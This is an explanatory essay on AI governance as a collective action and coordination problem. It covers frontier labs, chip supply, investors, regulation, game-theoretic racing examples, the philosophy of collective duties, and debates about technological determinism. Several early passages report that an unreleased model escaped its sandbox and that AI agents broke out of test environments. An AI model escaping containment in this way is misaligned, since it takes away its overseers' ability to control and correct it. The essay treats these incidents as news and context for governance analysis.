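# Collective action and coordination problems in steering AI development

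## Who shapes AI development, and why no one controls it

Many organisations shape the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies train the models, the large programs that learn from data and then answer questions, write software or do research. Other firms make the chips and own the data centres, and investors pay for much of this work. Governments regulate these companies and also rely on them to compete with other governments. Each can make AI development somewhat faster, slower or safer, but none can control its direction. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser calls AI governance polycentric, a term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom for a system with several centres of decision, overlapping responsibilities and no final authority over the whole.

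### Developers, suppliers and investors

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, have the most direct influence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. They can also stop training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that a coming model might cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. But the pause applied only to OpenAI, and a developer that stops for long while its rivals carry on can expect to lose customers and staff to them.

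Some of those rivals release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone can download the weights and use them to run or alter the model, and the developer cannot take them back. The British government's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking skills of such models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If a frontier developer withholds a dangerous capability, it therefore stays out of general circulation only until an open-weight model catches up.

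How long that takes depends on who is measuring. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a composite index of tests and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days. (Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A finished model falls back a day with every day that passes, until its maker releases the next one.)

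Other measures mostly give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, but six to seven months for hacking skills. In April, CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, because developers can tune models to questions they have seen. All of these figures measure past progress. A company considering a slowdown needs to know its lead, meaning how long a follower would take to reach the company's present capability. That equals the measured lag only if the follower now advances as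 fast as the leader did from the same point.

Chinese companies might not take the lead if American ones slowed down. They owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is arguing a case against China, so its conclusion warrants some caution. If it is right, Chinese developers would slow down to some extent whenever American ones did.

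Training large models requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and its supply depends heavily on a handful of firms. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. A frontier AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory and specialised packaging to join the parts. In 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the advanced processor chips, so memory and packaging were the bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* points out that a shortage of any one component can limit how fast AI compute grows and affect who gets it.

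Ownership of the finished chips is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It ranks Google as the largest owner. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors, gets its compute from Google and Amazon.

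In principle, these suppliers could refuse to serve a developer that skimped on safety, but they would lose some of their biggest customers, who could move to another cloud. They also have less control over the overall pace of AI development than their market shares suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that leading developers can still increase their compute faster than total chip production grows, by taking a larger share of the chips. They may no longer be able to do this within a few years, which would give the suppliers much more control.

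Investors can fund AI developers or withhold money from them. At present they are funding them, and capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how this affects a company that wants to be careful. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. When the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown that month, AI stocks fell. An investor worried about safety can sell, but the buyer will be someone less worried.

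### Governments, employees and the public

Only governments can compel AI developers, whether by licensing the technology, taxing it or banning it. The United States already uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips. According to a Just Security essay written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, most governments hold back for fear of driving the industry abroad. The essay also cites a dilemma David Collingridge described half a century ago: a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify control, but controlling it has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are plain. In a recent case of hesitation, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). American states and cities also pass AI laws, but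 a state's law applies only to those who do business there, and Congress can override it.

The Just Security essay describes the situation as a tragedy in which the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. That description was fair when the essay appeared, but it fits less well now that a leading developer has paused its own training and explained why.

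International bodies have even less power to compel. The OECD and UNESCO have adopted principles, standards organisations write technical norms, and the Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI, with exceptions for areas such as national security. All of this depends on the consent of states, and the states that matter most are rivals. Some people have therefore called for a single global agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would be premature, because no one government or body has the capacity for the job, and that a loose network of institutions will adapt faster and survive the failure of any one part. It concedes that broad agreement on some matters, such as military AI, is impossible without agreement between the United States and China.

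Employees have more influence over AI development than their formal positions suggest. Researchers at a frontier developer know things about its models that outsiders do not, and they can resign or speak out. In September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed the warning. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links such warnings and resignations to a staff meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked about coordinating a pause with rivals. The employees' influence is hard to separate from that of disclosures, at around the same time, about AI agents breaking out of their test environments. Employees can also use resignation as leverage only once, and the company can hire replacements.

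Users influence AI development through their spending, which goes mostly to cheap and capable models. The House committee found that American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models because of their cost, the freedom to customise them and their near-frontier performance. Safety is harder for a buyer to see. Voters could demand it through the legislature, but they face organised opposition there. The AI industry has a political fund, Leading the Future, which lobbies for friendly policies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its leading donors, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

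### Two kinds of problem

Most of these limits depend on what others are likely to do. The developer worries about its rivals, and the government about where the industry will go. Game theory studies choices like these, in which the best move for one actor depends on the moves of others. The discussion below uses four of its terms.

Suppose that ten boat owners share a fishing ground, and each earns 20 a year with one net. A second net earns its owner 3 more, but it also reduces the fish stock, which costs the ten owners 1 each. The owner who adds the net comes out 2 ahead, whatever the other nine do. Adding a second net is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each ends the year with 20 + 3 − 10 = 13. An owner who then went back to one net would give up 3 and recover only 1. The outcome is therefore an *equilibrium*,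 a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet all ten would have earned 20 if they had each kept to one net. Actors have a *collective action problem* when each does what is best for itself and together they produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

In a hypothetical example, two companies, A and B, each have a new model ready and must decide whether to test it for six months or for one. The invented figures below show how well A does in each case, with higher numbers being better. B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

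| A tests for | B tests for | A's result if beating B to market pays well | A's result if it pays little |
|---|---|---|---|
| six months | six months | 3 | 4 |
| one month | six months | 4 | 3 |
| one month | one month | 2 | 2 |
| six months | one month | 1 | 1 |

When beating the other company to market is very profitable, the companies are in the same position as the boats. Each does better by testing for only one month, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other tests for longer, and 2 instead of 1 if the other also tests for one month. So both hurry and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing for longer.

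Where it brings little benefit, only the top two figures have changed places, and the problem is different. A now does best by matching B, whether B tests for six months or for one, so both outcomes are equilibria. This is a *coordination problem*, in which there are several stable outcomes and the actors need to settle on the same one. Neither company has to sacrifice anything to reach the better outcome, but each has to expect the other to choose it. Companies that all want to slow down also have to pick the same way of doing it, and frontier developers had discussed three different proposals by October 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

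### Aims, beliefs and trust

Actors may fail to agree on restraint because they want different outcomes, because they hold different beliefs about the risk, or because they do not trust each other to hold back. These causes look similar from the outside but call for different remedies.

A single organisation can have differing aims. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay supporting shared limits on AI, considers the technology from commercial, national and human points of view. From the commercial point of view, it says that competition drives progress, and from the national one, that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. Someone who accepts both points and the case for limits must still decide which comes first. Between states, the aims may be completely incompatible, since two governments cannot each be ahead of the other.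 More evidence about the dangers of AI would not remove that conflict, although it might persuade one side that being ahead is worth less than it thought.

Actors who want the same thing can make different choices because their beliefs differ. In the version of the testing game where beating B to market brings a large reward, A gains 1 by hurrying, whatever B does. Suppose A learns that a model with only one month of testing might cause an accident that would reduce A's payoff by 20. If the chance of the accident is 5%, the expected loss is also 1, and A has no reason to prefer either option. A company that thinks the chance is 10% will test for six months whatever its rival does, while one that thinks it is 2% will hurry.

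People also disagree about how close the competition is, which affects how much would be lost by slowing down. Until July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the race had been reset overnight. But the same model trailed by a wide margin on hacking tasks. Better measurement could settle much of this disagreement.

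Trust is about what each actor expects the other to do, and how much it helps depends on the game. In the version where beating B to market brings little gain, let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing for six months. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from testing for six months and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from testing for one month, so the longer test is better when *p* is above one half. Anything that raises *p* past that point, such as a way to inspect B's work, is enough to make A prefer the longer test. In the other version, trust does not help, because A would do better by rushing even if it were certain that B would test for six months. The companies then need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 1 for a rushed release.

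It is rarely clear which kind of coordination problem a real dispute involves. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models even while they voiced concerns about them. Each government may want to win more than it wants to be safe, may think the danger is real but small, or may be one that would gladly slow down but doesn't believe the other would follow. The companies' behaviour could have the same three explanations, though Martin thinks they clearly see it as an assurance problem, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is willing to slow down unless it can be sure the other won't take advantage.

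In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be hard for anyone to stop the creation of AI far beyond human ability, because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of actors building it keeps growing. The argument was convenient for them, since they were building it themselves, but the number of actors has not fallen since. With so many actors, it is not obvious whom a statement such as "we should slow down" is addressed to, and the question of what should be done may have no answer if no one is in a position to do it. Predicting what these companies and governments will do might be more useful than telling them what to do. If some of them can agree on some of what they do, how much would that achieve?

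## What "we should" means when there is no single decision-maker

We can work out what would be best for the world without knowing who could bring it about. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) calculates the best date to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The calculation counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that medicine would improve enough after a successful launch to raise this to 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill them all. In the simplest case, the only options are to launch now or never. Launching now then gives people more expected years of life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

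The answer changes if waiting is also an option. Safety research reduces the risk in the meantime, but people keep dying of other causes. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.1 months, which brings the risk down to about 18.6%. Another year would take about two percentage points off that. But about 2.5% of people would die during the year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the extra year would cost about as much as it gained. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. (All this leaves out future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile for their sake, if waiting made extinction less likely.)

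Near the end of the paper, Bostrom admits that he wrote "as if the world had a knob for different dates". Nobody has such a knob, and trying to reach the best date could produce a much worse one. People would also disagree about which date to choose. According to Bostrom, the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

### Why a best date is not a policy

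Bostrom makes this admission under the heading "Theory of second best", a term from economics. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others can make things worse.

Suppose that a careful company and a careless one are both close to superintelligence. If both wait a year, the result is worth 10 to the world, and if neither waits, it is worth 6. If only the careful company waits, the careless one launches first, and the result is worth 4. The ideal is for both to wait, but if the careless company refuses, the careful one makes the outcome worse by waiting alone. Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the assumption that getting closer to an ideal must be an improvement. Knowing the ideal can still help, because it shows what is missing, but the best remedy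 may be something the ideal does not contain. For instance, the careful company might give its safety methods to the careless one, which would be unnecessary if both were waiting.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In some, the work moves to less scrupulous developers, into secret programmes, or into the armed forces under a national security exemption. In others, a short moratorium becomes permanent or the machinery for enforcing it becomes totalitarian. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. Even an unsuccessful campaign could do damage, because if no catastrophe followed, people would be less inclined to listen to the next warning. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these outcomes, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully but only weak evidence that pausing is worse than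 carrying on.

The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom thinks a leading company that uses some of its lead for extra precautions would avoid many of them, because its pause would end when a competitor caught up. A government moratorium could last longer and go wrong in more ways. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere. His discussion of real pauses therefore distinguishes between actors, although his calculation did not. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He still offers a motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to the capability quickly and being ready to slow down before deploying it, but it is not clear who is supposed to follow it.

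The same problem affects a sentence that many people would accept: "AI development should be slowed." It could mean any of these:

- It would be better if AI development were slower.
- Some particular company or government should slow it.
- AI developers, or people in general, have a duty to slow it together, although they have no common organisation.
- They have a duty to set up an organisation that could slow it.

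### Evaluations and instructions

In *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, Schroeder (2010) separates the first two meanings with the story of Luckless Larry. Larry's parents have died, his wife has left him, he has lost his job and health insurance, and he has just learned that he has kidney disease. If anyone deserves to win the lottery, Larry does, so in one sense he ought to win it. But a friend giving him advice would not tell him that he ought to win it.

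Schroeder calls the first sense evaluative. It means roughly that something would be the case if things were ideal, as in "there ought to be world peace". The second sense is deliberative, and relates an agent to an action. It bears directly on what to advise the agent, and it settles the agent's question of what to do. The agent must be able to perform the action and is accountable for not performing it. This sense is close to obligation but not identical, since one obligation can be overridden by a weightier one. The claim that Larry ought to win the lottery has none of these features.

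Grammar often shows which sense is possible. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill, but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" cannot, although both sentences describe the same kiss. Schroeder's explanation is that the deliberative "ought" applies to the subject of the sentence. If so, "AI development should be slowed" can only be an evaluation, because AI development cannot take advice. Many philosophers and linguists reject the distinction and hold that "ought" always applies to a whole state of affairs. Even if they are right, agreeing that slower development would be better leaves open who is responsible for slowing it.

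A claim about what "we should" do can be correct without settling what any particular company or government should do. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be holding AI development back quite a lot. Carlsmith accepts that no actual company or government is that civilisation, and says the hard questions are about which kinds of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice.

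"We should slow down" can be advice to "we" provided that "we" refers to an agent, and a company can be one. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) adopts the conditions for group agency that Christian List and Philip Pettit set out in *Group Agency*. A group agent must form a view of the world, have goals, be rational, and act, and it must do all this reliably.

A group agent must be rational, so it is more than a collection of people who vote. Suppose a board of three will delay a new model if the model is dangerous and a delay would make it safer.

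| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay help? | Delay the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board takes a majority vote on all three questions, it contradicts itself. It can avoid this with a rule, such as voting only on the first two questions and accepting the conclusion that follows from those votes. Under that rule, it will delay the model, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision is the board's own, and outsiders can dispute the decision, hold the company to it and blame the company for it.

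By this standard, OpenAI and the United States government are agents, but the AI industry is not, because it has no procedure for making decisions as a group.

Naming an agent also limits what we can ask of it. If "ought" implies "can", it makes no sense to tell OpenAI to slow AI development everywhere, because it controls only its own. But being unwilling is different from being unable. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, says he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could. He also argues that Bill, an imagined man too lazy and selfish to bring himself to take out his rubbish, is still required to do it. A company that says it cannot pause because its investors would object is probably in a similar position to Bill, though with a better excuse. The consequences of pausing may be a good reason to carry on, but because the company could pause, it has to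 defend its choice.

### Duties without an organisation

Most of the people who could affect AI do not belong to a single group agent, and philosophers disagree about whether they can have duties together. In 1970 Virginia Held described bystanders who watch one person beat another to death. Held thought the bystanders were morally responsible for failing to act as a group if two or more of them could very probably have subdued the attacker without serious injury. Radenovic (2024) quotes a 1998 paper in which Held takes a different view, that the responsibility of a random gathering is distributed among its members. Radenovic agrees that responsibility falls on individuals but thinks it careless to speak of it as divided among them.

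Schwenkenbecher objects to Held's first view on the ground that only agents can have duties, and a crowd of bystanders is not an agent. But no single bystander could have stopped the attacker, so none had a duty to do it alone. Schwenkenbecher instead proposes a joint duty, which individuals hold together without forming a new agent. For example, five strangers come upon a car crash, and it takes all of them to save the driver: two to warn the traffic, one to call an ambulance, and two to pull the driver out and give first aid. If the five do nothing, each of them is to blame for not joining in.

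People can have a joint duty only if they can act jointly. They need a shared goal, and each must believe that the others will do their part. Schwenkenbecher concludes that humanity as a whole cannot have a joint duty to end poverty or limit climate change, because billions of scattered people cannot act jointly. The same reasoning would rule out a joint duty of humanity to slow down AI.

Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, defends duties that fall on humanity as a whole. He argues that an obligation can belong to one party and be addressed to another. For example, when young children are required to keep quiet at the theatre, the requirement is addressed to their parents, who have to do more than keep quiet themselves. Likewise, an obligation of humanity is addressed to individual people, each of whom should do something suitably related to fulfilling it. Wringe's historical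 example is Germany in 1945, when no German state existed that could put Nazi officials on trial. One might still think that the German people had a responsibility to hold those officials legally liable for their crimes. No individual could put anyone on trial, but individuals could help to set up a state with courts.

In a later paper, *Global obligations, collective capacities, and ‘ought implies can’*, Wringe also denies that "ought implies can" rules out such duties. Some things are true of people together without being true of any one of them or of an organisation. For instance, a crowd can surround a building, although none of its members can. This seems right about crowds, but it is less clear that it helps with AI, because each party may have its own reasons not to take part.

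The size of the group matters a good deal. Petersson notes in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* that Held and others drew their conclusions from small groups and then applied them to large-scale failures. Frontier developers are few enough to resemble the strangers at the crash, and their chief executives can telephone one another. But the strangers all want the driver to live, and they risk little by helping. Rival companies may have a great deal to lose, and they are not confident that the others will do their part. So it is doubtful that they already have a joint duty to slow down, though they would be much closer to having one if they trusted each other.

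A more modest view is that people who could solve a problem only as an organised group have a duty to form one. Schwenkenbecher attributes this view to Larry May and Stephanie Collins, and Wringe reaches much the same conclusion about the Germans. Each person has to take only steps that an individual can take, such as calling a meeting or drafting an agreement. The view may look circular, since forming a group is itself something people do together. Wringe replies that individuals must be able to create a group agent without already being one, because otherwise no group agent could ever have existed. Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, suggests working out which groups have obligations by first asking what each member would have to do if the group had one.

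The duty to organise has limits. Someone can fulfil it by trying to organise others, even if nobody joins and AI development doesn't slow. The organisation might also be worse than the problem. Carlsmith doubts that a body with the powers of a world government would be desirable even if it made AI much safer, because of the other risks of concentrating so much power.

### When everyone has an excuse

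Suppose the companies have no joint organisation and don't trust each other. Each says that slowing down alone would be pointless or harmful, and each is right. Has anyone done wrong?

Estlund's book *Utopophobia* approaches this question through two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die without an operation, though not painfully. Slice would have to cut and Patch would have to stitch up the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient dies in agony. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice was right not to cut, given that nobody was going to stitch, and Patch could not stitch a wound that did not exist. Three claims now seem true:

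1. It is morally wrong that the patient is left to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. Neither doctor had an obligation to act differently.

They cannot all be true. In *The Puzzle of Plural Obligation*, Estlund (2019) stresses that the difficulty arises for any requirement on several agents who do not form a group agent, and does not come from setting an unrealistically high standard.

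Estlund gives up the second claim and proposes that some moral requirements, which he calls plural requirements, apply to a combination of actions without being any agent's obligation. For two AI companies, A and B, it would be a plural requirement that both slow down if B is obliged to slow down when A does, A is obliged to slow down when B does, and it ought to be the case that both do. The last condition is needed because the first two create no obligation while both companies are racing.

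That condition is also the weak point. In *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*, Southwood (2021) responds to a different remark of Estlund's by arguing that a claim about what ought to be the case makes no demand on anyone. If the claim is not satisfied, the world is not as it should be, but it does not follow that anyone has done wrong. Applied to the doctors, this means that the only condition they violate is evaluative. It is bad that the patient dies, but Estlund has not explained why it is also wrong. *Structural Injustice, and the Piacular* quotes him still asking in 2024 how a social structure could be "not only bad but also wrong" apart from what individuals do wrong.

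The objection seems sound, but the two conditional obligations still hold, and they are the useful part. They imply that each company can call slowing down pointless only while the other refuses to do it. The companies' excuse is also weaker than the doctors' in one respect. Slice knows that Patch will go golfing regardless, and so has no reason to call and ask. Companies seldom know that about each other, and one that has never asked has little basis for claiming that the others would have refused.

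Zofia Stemplowska has a different objection, which is that Slice and Patch were never able to save the patient. She compares them to two strangers in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, who will save a life only if they press the same number. Each can press any button, but they cannot reliably press the same one. If they choose at random, their chance is one in 1,000. Estlund replies that the doctors, unlike the strangers, know exactly what their parts are. (He adds that the strangers might well both press button 1, because it stands out.)

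AI companies fall somewhere between the two cases. Each knows how to stop a training run, but does not know which of the competing slowdown proposals its rivals would follow. If the companies settled on one proposal, each would know what it was supposed to do and could not blame confusion for failing to do it, though none would be more willing to slow down.

### Whether the question is empty

A sceptic might dismiss all talk of what humanity should do about AI with a short argument:

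1. If something ought to be done, there must be an agent who ought to do it.
2. Humanity is not an agent.
3. So it makes no sense to ask what humanity ought to do about AI.

The first step is wrong about evaluations. There ought to be world peace, whether or not anyone can bring it about. This does not make evaluations idle, because agents use them in making other decisions. Bostrom mentions limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws against laying off workers. Governments consider such measures mainly for other reasons, but all of them would probably slow AI down a little, and a legislator needs to know whether to count that as a cost or a benefit. (Second best still applies. Slower AI might be better in general, and worse if it comes about because the most careful country taxed its data centres.)

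The first step is much more plausible for instructions, because it would be odd to instruct someone who does not exist. Wringe would weaken the step so that an obligation needs only someone to whom it can be addressed, and Estlund would drop it for plural requirements.

The second step, that humanity is not an agent, is true at present. Wringe accepts that the world's population does not qualify as one on most accounts of group agency, but he sees no reason in principle why it could not organise itself into one. In any case, the step doesn't apply to existing agents such as OpenAI, which can decide whether to train its next model, and Congress, which can decide whether to license it.

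The conclusion therefore holds only for an instruction to humanity as a whole to slow AI down now. This is narrower than the sceptic wants, though it does count against open letters demanding that all developers pause at once. Such a pause may be what would be best, but as a practical proposal, the conditions that would make it worth following must also be likely to hold. Estlund accepts this test for proposals, though not for principles of justice. If half the developers are going to ignore the demand, the rest need different advice.

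The duty to organise holds up especially well under this argument, because it applies even to people who have not decided whether AI should slow down. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", by which he means creating the ability to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that it is necessary. Even a government that is unsure about the risk has a reason to want that ability.

The sceptic can still argue that companies and governments are not really agents, because competition determines what they do. That is a claim about markets and rival states, so analysing the word "ought" cannot settle it.

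## How competition limits choice, and whether the course of AI is already fixed

Competition can leave a company or a government free to choose but make every option except one very damaging to it. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks this explains much of the history of technology. Dafoe developed the idea in a doctoral thesis and a 2015 paper, and explained it again in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours.

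The idea that the course of AI is already fixed belongs to a long argument about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies have to adapt to the result. Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. Later historians and sociologists studied how particular inventions came about and found people pursuing competing ideas, some of which failed. For example, nothing in the early history of the bicycle guaranteed its present design.

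Dafoe noticed that scholars who study individual decisions mostly conclude that people choose their technologies, while scholars who study centuries mostly conclude that they don't. Both may be right about what they study. People who have watched wind and thrown stones make waves might scoff at the idea that the moon moves the sea. The idea is correct, but its supporters still have to explain how the moon does it. Scholars who conclude that people don't choose their technologies likewise have to explain what prevents them from choosing.

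### How one group's choice limits another's

Dafoe explains the long-run patterns by selection among groups:

1. A new technology makes a new way of producing, fighting or living possible. Nobody has to use it.
2. One group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger as a result.
3. That group competes with others for markets, resources or territory.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose ground to those who have.

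Dafoe adapts an old saying to argue that technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This competition need not involve fighting. Governments and companies can foresee a defeat and adapt before it happens, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane to find out that it is bad. This makes the theory harder to test, because one can always attribute a decision to a threat when it really had other causes.

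Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had chosen a less competitive path and then faced clearly external pressure. His example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century. They gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, Japan did without firearms for about 200 years. Then, in 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon, handed out white flags for the Japanese to wave when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return in a year with more ships. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen. Its successors sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and a few decades later Japan was a great power.

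The pressure worked only under certain conditions. The advantage has to be large, as it was for the Americans with their steamships and modern cannon. A small advantage can go unused for a long time. Britain kept its local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until the Second World War made their inefficiency too expensive. The rivalry also has to be real. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, points out that the sea protected Japan, and that a country on the steppes of Asia could not safely have fallen so far behind.

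Finally, there must be no agreement or authority that can hold the rivals back. Japan's feudal lords had strong reasons to arm against each other, but the shogun restrained them by controlling the gunmakers. This restraint failed against a foreign navy, which was outside his control.

Smith's *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan* describes as a mythology the familiar story of a small, isolated, feudal country that modernised after Perry opened it. China also faced the Western powers but took a different path. *Geopolitics and Asia’s Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2016) argues that such a threat gives small states a clear incentive to centralise and modernise but gives large states conflicting incentives. So states can suffer severely for responding badly to competition, even when it doesn't force a particular response.

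Leading AI companies meet the first two conditions, because better models bring in a great deal of money and several rivals are close behind. Dafoe's mechanism shows what will probably happen to a company that holds back while its rivals are free not to. It does not show that the companies have no choice, because whether they meet the third condition depends partly on what they and their governments do.

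### The claim that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

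Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, taxes, currency and a professional army, as the Spanish did, although the two peoples had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

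From this they argue that AI will replace human workers, not just assist them. Even with a better vacuum, each room still needs a cleaner. Fully autonomous robots remove that limit, because a factory can build a thousand of them. The same reasoning applies to almost any job, so companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved will fall behind those that don't. Attempts to hold back useful technologies have failed before. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and had to give up within five years.

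Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for someone else to do it. They favor hastening it because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures. Their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job at Mechanize.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case is weak evidence of what happens when most of the people able to develop something agree not to. The examples also include only things that somebody did invent, so we can't use them to estimate how many possible inventions nobody made.

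The comparison with the Aztecs is weaker still. In the reply *Technocalvinism*, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs. The Romans had an exceptionally durable concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years.

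These examples refute the claim that every society finds the same solutions, but they fit Dafoe's mechanism quite well. The Aztecs faced no neighbour with carts until the Spanish landed. AI developers are not isolated in this way, since they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

Drago's more serious objection is that the thesis changes halfway through. It begins as a claim about technology in general, but once nuclear power and human cloning come up, it covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. If we then judge the size of an advantage by whether people gave the technology up, no case could count against the thesis. The objection is fair, but we can address it by asking what people could reasonably have expected to gain when they decided to hold back.

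Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use past predictions about technology to examine whether transformative AI is inevitable. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected the pace of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics' forecasts have been no more accurate. Theodore Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable has to be certain of several things, including that machines can have real intelligence and that progress will stay exponential.

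Some of the doubts they report have held up poorly, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI which learns from people will not outperform them. Their point about certainty is still sound. They add that belief in inevitability encourages companies and states to race, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

### Technologies that people held back

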